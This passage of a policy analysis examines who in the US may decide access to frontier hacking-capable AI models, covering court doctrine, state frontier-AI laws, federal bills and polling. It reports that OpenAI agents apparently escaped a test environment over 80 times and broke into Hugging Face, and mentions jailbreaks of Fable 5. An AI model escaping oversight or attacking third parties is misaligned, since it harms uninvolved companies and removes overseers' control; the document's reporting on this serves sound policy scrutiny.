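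If judges do treat models as speech, they will have to decide which licensing procedures are acceptable. The standard answer comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a Baltimore theater owner challenged a law requiring a state board to approve films. The Supreme Court held that the censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and prove that a film is unprotected. The board could hold a film back only for a short, fixed time before a judge reviewed it, and the judge had to decide quickly.

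The Court has since relaxed these requirements for licensing rules that don't depend on content, such as permits for events in a park. Officials still need standards clear enough to prevent favoritism. A rule based on a model's measured ability to break into computers might qualify for the relaxed requirements, but a secret threshold would have trouble meeting even those.

The June executive order's program would clearly fail *Freedman* if it were mandatory and models were speech. It provides no judicial review and sets no limit on how long partners may have a model before the public does. The export exemption creates a similar problem. Congress kept most export decisions out of court, which makes them easier to defend under the APA but harder to defend as a licensing system for speech. The *Bernstein* panel objected to this combination of broad discretion and little court review.

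Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the *Freedman* model because the government would have to go to court before blocking a release. *Freedman* matters less to OpenAI's blueprint, which would require testing but wouldn't let CAISI block a release. The blueprint's deadlines would still limit delay.

A court could still strike down a program that the government calls voluntary. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. It couldn't ban anything, but the distributors stopped selling the books, and the Supreme Court treated the system as censorship. To challenge a White House request on the same ground, a developer would have to show that its model is speech and that officials conveyed a threat. The June 12 letter might help show a threat, since OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later.

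### New powers from old statutes

Recent Supreme Court decisions make it riskier for the executive to base an access system on statutes Congress wrote for other purposes. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended *Chevron* deference, a 40-year-old rule under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now decide for themselves what such a law means.

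*Loper Bright* gives developers limited help against export controls because the Court based it on the APA's section on judicial review, and export law is exempt from that section. A developer prosecuted for violating an export order could ask the judge to interpret the law without deference, but individuals convicted of willful violations face up to 20 years in prison. Few executives would take that risk to test their reading of the law. *Loper Bright* matters more if the government relies on the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers.

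Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from relying on a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal. Judges look at whether the claimed power is new, how much of the economy it affects, and whether Congress has considered granting it and declined.

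A nationwide licensing system built on the Defense Production Act's allocation power would be an obvious target for a major questions challenge, because it would put that power to a new use and Congress has debated AI licensing without passing it. A restriction on two models is less clearly a major question, but a developer could cite the House bill to extend export controls to remote use as evidence that Congress hasn't yet granted that authority.

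In February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) doesn't let the president impose tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case.

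The tariff ruling is a warning against finding large powers in general words, but it leaves much of the government's case on foreign access intact. Congress didn't mention tariffs in IEEPA, whereas it expressly let the president block or prohibit certain transactions with foreigners. A ban on selling model subscriptions abroad is much closer to that text than a tax on imports. (The exemption for informational materials would still be a problem.)

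### What courts do poorly

Courts are slow compared with access decisions. Lin's temporary order came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is fast for a federal case. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days even though it expedited its case. If Anthropic had sued over the June 12 letter the same evening and won in 17 days, the ruling would have come one day before Commerce lifted the restrictions. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted only 12 days.

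A company can also win its case without changing the outcome. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had denied Hesai a fair chance to respond, but it sent the decision back without removing the label. After such a ruling, officials can correct the procedure and reach the same result. A judge can require them to give a reason and consider the evidence, but can't decide for them how many vulnerabilities a model must find before it is too dangerous to release, or whether water utilities should get it before banks.

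Lawsuits also mainly pressure the government to allow releases. A developer can sue the government for holding back its model, but a hospital that thinks a company is about to release a dangerous model generally can't sue the government for failing to stop it, because no law requires the government to act and courts rarely accept a fear of future attacks as an injury. The hospital would have to wait until someone hacked it and then sue the developer for damages. Similarly, California sued OpenAI in November only after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

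## What can the states decide?

States have a general power to protect the health and safety of people within their borders, so they don't need to search old statutes for authority as the president does. They can also act before an attack happens. California could in principle pass a law that let an official stop a model's release there. No state has passed such a law. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier models since 2025, but none lets a state official approve, block or limit a release.

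### What the three laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. This kind of cutoff is called a compute threshold. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

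A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. When it deploys a new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments for models it uses internally. All frontier developers, large or not, have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

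Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than OpenAI spent on its search for Linux flaws.

SB 53 affects access indirectly, by requiring developers to publish a report when they deploy a model. A model counts as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving a model to a small group of companies so they can search their own code would therefore probably count, and the developer would have to publish the report then, rather than months later at the general launch. The report has to describe general restrictions on use, but it doesn't have to name the early users or explain why the developer chose them.

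California's attorney general can also penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework. Anthropic and OpenAI keep most of their rules for choosing early users outside their frameworks, but the state could enforce those rules if either company moved them there.

SB 53 fits the 2026 dispute over hacking models less well. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also act without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore seems to exclude a criminal who uses a model to write an exploit and then personally breaks into a hospital's network, as well as a thousand small break-ins that together cause $1 billion in damage.

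New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run it and can write further reporting rules. (The department is a less odd choice than it sounds, since it has regulated banks' cybersecurity for years.)

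One section of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is closer to business registration than to a licensing system like drug approval. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the section sets no safety standard for the model. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid share, which wouldn't deter a company with $500 million in revenue.

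Illinois went further on outside scrutiny with Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6. *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes the law's main addition, a yearly independent audit of each large developer's safety practices. The state learns from the audit whether a company's safety practices are adequate, but the company still decides whether to release a model.

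| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed July 6, 2026 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |
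| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

### SB 1047

California's legislature had earlier passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to build in a way to shut them down completely, prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Even SB 1047 wasn't a licensing law, because the developer would have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable. The attorney general could then have asked a court to stop a release, which no current state law provides for.

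Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 kept a compute threshold anyway but dropped the shutdown requirement and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. New York's legislature passed a version of RAISE in June 2025 that also banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban.

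*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the toughest state proposals failed while those that matched what companies already did became law. None of the newer bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes a shutdown duty. States therefore lack control over releases mostly for political reasons, since legislators considered stronger powers and gave them up under heavy opposition from industry. They might decide differently after a serious attack.

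### California's suit against OpenAI

States can also use general laws that aren't specific to AI. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

The suit brings claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and under public nuisance law, which lets officials stop conduct that endangers the public at large. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI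 admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to provide details of all the incidents.

OpenAI replied in a statement that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has found. It also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July (quoted in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, an Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

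These older laws may cover more than SB 53 does. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in property damage, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A nuisance claim has no such threshold, but California has to show that the danger to the public is substantial and unreasonable. OpenAI will presumably argue that it has fixed the problem.

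Bonta wants civil penalties, the profits OpenAI made from the alleged practices, and a court order requiring it to change them. The order could matter most for access, even though the suit concerns testing and not release. If a judge required certain safeguards before OpenAI could test its strongest models, building them might delay its launches. A settlement could impose the same requirement sooner. Other developers might adopt similar safeguards to avoid being sued, without any official having reviewed their models.

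The suit also makes it riskier for developers to make promises about safety. They could respond by saying less, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and prohibits misleading statements about them. The two laws work well together because these developers can't avoid a deception claim by keeping quiet.

Nuisance cases are slow and hard to predict, though, while frontier models go out of date in months. Local governments in California began suing makers of lead paint in 2000, and the case ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law doesn't cover the sale of lawful products.

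Lawsuits after harm give developers another reason to refuse doubtful requests for access, because an attorney general is very unlikely to sue over a defensive tool that reached a water utility three months too late.

At least eight other states already had cases against OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida's suit includes a nuisance claim and names Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

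Private groups have asked for much more than Bonta has. On November 12, Public Citizen and three other organizations filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if the unfair practice cost them money or property, which may be a serious obstacle for advocacy groups. If they overcome it, a single state judge would have to decide whether to halt development, a question Congress hasn't settled.

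### The federal effort to displace state law

The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. Its supporters in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on most of them, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill.

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order couldn't cancel any state law, because that normally takes an act of Congress or a federal rule based on one. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum couldn't override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even though the president was trying to carry out a treaty obligation. The task force therefore has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

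In April 2026 the Justice Department also intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That argument wouldn't help much against SB 53 or RAISE, which don't deal with discrimination.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered burdensome. The most detailed response was the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft released in June. It would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the *development* of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* predicts that this would affect SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law most, but notes that many state laws regulate both development and use.

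The draft exempts laws of general applicability, so California's suit against OpenAI could probably continue, although OpenAI might argue that an order about testing regulates development. The draft also exempts laws on distributing or offering AI systems. Its literal text could stop New York from requiring a safety framework but let the state restrict who may use a finished model. The drafters may not have intended this result, and no state has tried such a restriction, but the example shows how hard it is to separate building a model from releasing it.

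Federal proposals in July still included preemption of state laws, as did a Senate draft in September and Anthropic's own draft in October, but the bills of late 2026 leave it out. This protects the three state laws for now, but it may make a federal bill harder to pass, because companies have sought preemption in exchange for accepting federal rules. OpenAI's June blueprint, for example, proposed mandatory federal testing together with an end to state laws on the same risks.

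Even without a preemption clause, a federal law would displace any state rule that made it impossible to obey both. SB 53 tries to avoid such conflicts. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, and the act gives way wherever federal law preempts it or it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. (California also stops its own cities and counties from passing new rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, so Sacramento has the same worry about a patchwork that Washington does.)

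### One state's rules and everyone else

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred that states can't burden that commerce too heavily even when Congress hasn't legislated, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts almost always strike down a state law that favors local businesses over outsiders. Under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), they can also strike down a law that treats both alike if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

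Companies that sell in a state normally have to follow its rules. The closest recent precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from animals kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, and producers complained that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if in practice it controls business elsewhere.

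SB 53 and RAISE should survive this kind of challenge fairly easily. They treat local and outside developers alike, and publishing a report costs little compared with training a frontier model. A state power to block releases would be riskier. If a developer could keep a hosted model out of Illinois by blocking users there, as betting sites do in states where they can't operate, Illinois could argue that it was regulating only its own market. But a developer can't post a model's weights everywhere except Illinois, so a state order blocking their release would apply in effect to the whole country, and the burden on other states would be much harder to defend.

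California has a legal advantage over Illinois because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based in California, so the state can regulate what they do there as well as what they sell there. That makes a California veto easier to defend in court, but no fairer to an Ohio hospital that would lose access because of officials Ohio voters didn't elect.

Spillovers also run the other way. If one state let a dangerous model out, attackers could use it against computers in the other 49.

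### More power for the states?

The case for state action rests largely on Congress's inaction. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he argued that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Without state laws, no US law would specifically require frontier developers to publish a safety framework or report a serious incident.

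There's also some evidence that states can serve as policy laboratories. Legislators in California and New York considered mandatory outside assessments but removed them. Illinois adopted audits, and Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that the House draft built on the idea within weeks. But Illinois had not yet put audits into practice, so the states had tested only whether an audit requirement could pass, not whether audits make models safer. They haven't tested any method of deciding who gets a model.

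Existing state laws give little support to critics' main complaint, that developers face a patchwork of conflicting rules. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Deadlines for reporting incidents differ, which is a nuisance, but a company can meet the shortest one everywhere.

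The complaint would be much stronger if states began deciding who gets access and when. Suppose California required a developer to give a model to water utilities first, while New York required it to start with banks. The developer might manage both, but if Texas required an immediate public release, nobody would get a head start. Defenders across the country use much of the same software, so early access has to happen at roughly the same time everywhere.

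States also lack much of the information they would need. The federal threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, and CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may share what it learns from developers with the federal government, but it can't require the NSA to share information in return. A state official deciding whether to block a hacking model might not know that a foreign government already had a similar one, or was preparing an attack the model could help stop. Developers' confidential reports would provide only part of the missing information.

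States know more than the federal government about some of the defenders, however. They oversee water systems, hospitals and community banks, and they often know which ones have staff who could act on a list of vulnerabilities. The first partners Anthropic chose underrepresented these organizations. A state could identify them and vouch for them to whoever runs early access, without needing a veto over releases or a security clearance.

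## Should a government body hold this power at all?

A state can help local defenders get a model early without any power to block its release, and the federal government might also manage with less power than it now uses. But some government control already exists, because the White House has approved lists of partners and influenced release dates without a statute. Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, calls a standing government veto "already the status quo". Congress could leave that informal power alone, replace it with a legal one, or try to remove it and rely on other tools, such as liability.

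### The case for public control

When a developer sells access to a hacking model, only the developer and the customer agree to the terms. An attacker may use the model to steal the medical records of patients who had no chance to bargain for stricter safeguards. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality, and it means a deal can suit both parties and still be bad overall.

Sexton argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology for this reason, but it does not vet them all in the same way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each new drug before anyone can sell it, while carmakers certify their own models against federal standards and regulators can order a recall later. These precedents therefore support public safety standards more firmly than they support a permit for every release.

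The government also knows things that companies don't. An intelligence agency might learn that a foreign government is preparing to attack water systems, which is a reason to give water utilities a new model first. It might also learn that the same government already has a comparable model, and that would be a reason to hurry. Sexton wants the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security to take part in every review, and notes that private auditors would find it harder to get classified information.

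This is a good argument for giving officials a role but a weaker one for a veto, because they could instead brief company staff who hold security clearances. A veto would matter if officials couldn't reveal what they knew, or if the company ignored them. As far as outsiders can tell, the government's one order to restrict a model, the Fable 5 letter, followed another company's report of a jailbreak rather than secret intelligence.

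The democratic argument is that the public should be able to replace whoever makes choices that affect nearly everyone. People who depend on a bank or a power grid can't vote out OpenAI's board, but they can vote out a president or press Congress to change an agency's instructions. But elections are a slow remedy when models go out of date in months. Voters also can't punish a decision they never hear about, so the argument gives little support to the secret August framework.

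Public rules could also protect developers. RUSI points out that without a common standard, each company negotiates with officials alone, and a company the Pentagon has just labeled a supply chain risk has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request. A published rule would let that company show when officials are asking for more than the law requires.

### The case against, and the replies

Political favoritism is the most obvious danger. The Center for American Progress imagines one party's national committee getting early access before an election. It also imagines that a president could block one company's model but let a competitor release its own, perhaps a competitor in which the president's family has invested. No public evidence shows that either has happened. But Sexton asks whether officials would have treated a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as harshly as they treated one of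 Fable 5, given that the two models had similar capabilities.

The Center still thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, as long as the law guards against favoritism through disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. But a president who now has to stretch export law to restrict a model would then have a statute that explicitly allows it, and a company might find it harder to persuade a judge that officials had exceeded their authority. Whether the statute reduces favoritism depends on whether its safeguards can constrain a president who wants to ignore them.

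Another objection is regulatory capture, the charge David Sacks made against Dario Amodei's November plan. Large developers can afford the lawyers and auditors that a licensing system requires, and they employ many of the people who know enough to write its standards. RUSI adds that a close early-access relationship with the government can be a commercial advantage.

The Fable 5 episode also shows how much it helps to know the right officials. A Wall Street Journal story that Sexton cites traced the crackdown to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. A small security firm with the same jailbreak might never have got a meeting. Amazon builds its own models but has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it isn't clear that it stood to gain from the crackdown.

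But informal control is at least as easy to capture. In August, the largest developers saw a framework that their smaller competitors couldn't read. A statute could exempt small developers, and anyone could read it. Leaving the decision to the largest developers wouldn't solve the problem either, because they would control access without needing to capture a regulator.

The objection about delay is harder to dismiss. In June 2026 the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. A review of an AI model at a similar pace would last through several generations of models, and everyone, including water utilities, would have to wait for access.

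The best reply is to separate early access from public release, so that defenders can start work while the review continues. Sexton proposes tiered access of this kind and wants any decision to block a model to expire after a set time. The June executive order is less helpful because it puts the government's review first.

Critics also expect a gatekeeper to slow innovation. As the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) summarizes their case, AI already speeds up drug discovery, widens access to legal and medical expertise, and lets small businesses do work that once required large ones. A frontier model is a general tool, so officials who block it because it can hack also keep chemists from using it. RUSI expects restrictions to also push other countries toward open-weight models. Singapore's national AI program already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and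 Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

How much innovation suffers depends on how many models the rule covers and for how long. The 2026 restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 each ended within three weeks. A developer can also block dangerous requests and leave the rest of the model available, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The objection is therefore strong against a broad licensing system with no deadlines, but fairly weak against a short review of a few models. The present system hurts innovation too, because unexplained letters on a Friday evening discourage investment.

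In the long run, the most serious objection may be that this power sets a precedent for government control of speech. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release, and notes that Trump has already issued an executive order against "woke AI". Even without such a demand, a developer waiting for approval could guess which answers would please officials and train its model to give them.

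Courts haven't settled how far the First Amendment protects models, so developers can't count on that protection. Congress could limit the body's authority to measured capabilities, such as a model's ability to break into computers, and give it no say over political or cultural content. A written demand about content would then be plainly unlawful, though officials could still hint at one in a private phone call, as they can now.

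### What a delay buys

All of this would matter much less if attackers could download an equally capable model. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. RUSI is skeptical of such figures in general. It thinks the gap has narrowed sharply, with some open models approaching closed ones on cyber benchmarks, although closed models are still better at the hardest reasoning about exploits. An attack's success also depends on the attacker's skill and the software around the model, which a benchmark may not capture.

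Lee's November test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox fixes is a useful check because it came seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The task was easier than finding new flaws, so the result doesn't mean that open models had fully caught up. A gap of four to seven months still seems reasonable to plan with, though it may be shorter for easy tasks and longer for hard ones.

A US gatekeeper can't do much to lengthen that period, because the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that don't need its permission. It can affect how well defenders use the time.

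Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new closed model finds flaws in 100,000 systems, and attackers can't exploit them until an open-weight model catches up. If defenders patch a fixed share *p* of the still-exposed systems each week, the fraction still exposed after *n* weeks is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of exposed systems patched each week | Still exposed after 17 weeks (about 4 months) | Still exposed after 30 weeks (about 7 months) |
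|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70,900 | 54,500 |
| 5% | 41,800 | 21,500 |
| 10% | 16,700 | 4,200 |

In this example, patching twice as fast helps more than having nearly twice as much time. Defenders who patch 10% a week for 17 weeks leave fewer systems exposed than defenders who patch 5% a week for 30 weeks.

Delaying defenders' access to the model leaves more systems exposed. If the government examines it for four weeks first, defenders who patch 5% of the still-exposed systems each week have 13 weeks left before the open model arrives. About 51,300 systems are still exposed at that point, 9,500 more than without the delay.

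The outcome also depends on which organizations get early access. Suppose those organizations own only half of the systems, and the other half go unpatched until the tools spread. If the organizations with access patch 5% of their remaining exposed systems each week, about 71,000 systems in total are still exposed after 17 weeks. Lengthening the delay to 30 weeks would reduce that number to about 61,000, but giving everyone access at the start would reduce it to 41,800 after only 17 weeks.

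Defense is harder in practice because some attackers already have good tools, new code brings new flaws, and some hospital equipment is very hard to update. Publishing a fix also helps attackers work out what was wrong, so a burst of patches from well-equipped companies can increase the risk to organizations that install them slowly. A delay benefits those organizations only if someone helps them patch.

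### Alternatives to a gatekeeper

Liability would leave release decisions to developers but make them pay for harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft House bill, the SAFE AI Act, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That rule would fit the Hugging Face break-in well, since OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had no part in the test. It seems to fit ordinary crime less well, because if a model attacks a hospital at a customer's request, the customer intended the attack.

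Under a liability rule, no official has to predict which models are dangerous, and the developer, which knows the model best, has a reason to find out. But a victim would have to prove which model wrote an exploit, which is difficult when several could have written it. A disaster might also cost more than the developer is worth, and once a company faces bankruptcy, further damages no longer deter it. Chinese developers of open-weight models would mostly be beyond the reach of US courts. Liability also makes developers warier of giving access to defenders they can't easily vet.

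Mandatory insurance could deal with the bankruptcy problem. US nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if an accident exhausts one operator's coverage, while federal law caps their total liability. An AI insurer could charge careless developers more, but it would struggle to set premiums because it has little history of losses to work from, and one flaw in popular software could produce thousands of claims at once. If the law required coverage before release, an insurer could also block a model by refusing to write a policy, which would give control over release to a private company with less duty to explain its decisions than a government agency.

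Transparency duties are cheaper and much harder to abuse. Requiring a developer to publish its test results helps customers, researchers and voters judge it, without giving officials the power to favor some companies over others. The three state laws on frontier models already work largely this way. But a determined developer can publish alarming results and release the model anyway. Some details also have to stay private, because a full account of how a model broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack.

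Safeguards on use, such as identity checks, monitoring and refusals, target misuse without restricting most customers. They aren't reliable on their own. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Most of these safeguards also stop working once someone has downloaded the model's weights.

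RUSI also worries that attention to frontier models distracts from basic security, such as better login controls and resistance to phishing. Those measures work whether the attacker uses a closed model, an open one or none, so they are worth paying for under any system of access.

The case for relying on these tools is strongest when harm is limited, traceable and possible to stop once it starts, and weakest when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model far more dangerous than anything already available, because nobody could recall the model and a lawsuit might come too late to help. A power to stop a release adds the most in that case, which is much narrower than the set of launches the White House has influenced so far.

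### Who Americans want to decide

Americans are much more willing to give the government this power than to trust its judgment. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 80% of adults supported federal authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Only 49% said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety, though just 16% preferred the companies. When asked whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% didn't know enough to say. Verasight ran the poll on June 18 and 19, while Fable 5 was offline.

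Support for federal oversight depends heavily on how the question is worded, ranging from 59% to 78% in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. The low figure came from a question about national security testing that included critics' warnings about government influence over companies, and the high one from a choice between required safeguards and no regulation of AI systems. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) also reports a more relevant choice, between required and voluntary government review before release. Respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%, though only 50% of voters under 35 did.

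*National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), a survey of Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, found that 81% supported a federal power to delay a release. But the question assumed that national security experts had already found a serious threat, so the result is good evidence of support for an emergency power, but weaker evidence of support for routine licensing.

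Polls that offered other choices suggest that the public prefers a body with some independence. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), independent experts were the most popular choice, ahead of a new federal agency. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports strong support for a bipartisan agency in a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline*, far more people wanted the federal government to lead than wanted the states to, although a third weren't sure.

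| Poll and sponsor | Sample and date (2026) | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 people, February–March | Whether the federal government or states should "take the lead" on regulating AI | Federal 52%, states 15%, not sure 33% |
| ARI | About 750 Republican voters, May | Whether government should have "authority to delay public release" if experts find a serious cyber or biological threat | Yes 81%, no 8%, not sure 10% |
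| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 10–11 | Preference for "required review" or "voluntary review" before release | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 18–19 | Who should generally have the final say in safety disputes | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Harvard CAPS/Harris, in MediaPost | Voters, reported October 2 | Whether a bipartisan government agency should regulate AI | 74% in favor |
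| Navigator Research | Americans, October | Which three entities they most trust to regulate AI | Independent experts 48%, new FDA-like agency 33%, AI companies 21%, international organization 21%, none 17% |

These questions concern safety and regulation in general. None of them is about whether a bank or a rural hospital should get a model first, a decision officials have been making in private.

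Americans have little trust in AI companies or in politicians' ability to manage AI. A Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September found that 74% didn't trust the leaders of AI companies (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). An AP-NORC poll taken the same week found little confidence in either party to manage AI (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

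Confidence also seems to depend on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that, in a February survey, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. Democrats also generally favor regulation more than Republicans do, so their doubts are probably about the people running the government rather than regulation itself. If so, a body that answers only to the president could lose much of one party's confidence whenever the presidency passes to the other party.

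## What would the bills in Congress set up?

The three most developed bills on frontier AI would all give new powers to the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president. A December comparison by Hashim and colleagues found that each bill would create a new regulator inside the department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ most on whether a developer needs permission before releasing a model. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require permission, while Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not. The SAFE AI Act falls between them, because developers would have to meet federal standards and the Secretary of Commerce could stop a release.

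### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

FRONTIER began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the draft on June 4, two days after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Its section on frontier models would have required developers to disclose information about their models and get a form of outside audit, and would have barred them from retaliating against whistleblowers.

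The draft had critics in both parties. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft's three-year override of state laws on AI development had already brought Trahan significant pushback, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

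On July 23 the same six House members, three from each party, introduced the frontier part on its own as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment was in the news that week. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026) quotes one sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, citing it as a reason for the bill. Another, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called the bill "not perfect" but wanted something that could pass before this Congress ends.

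The July bill changed several details of the June draft. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The July bill drops that condition for its lowest tier, so a well-funded lab with no products would also have some duties.

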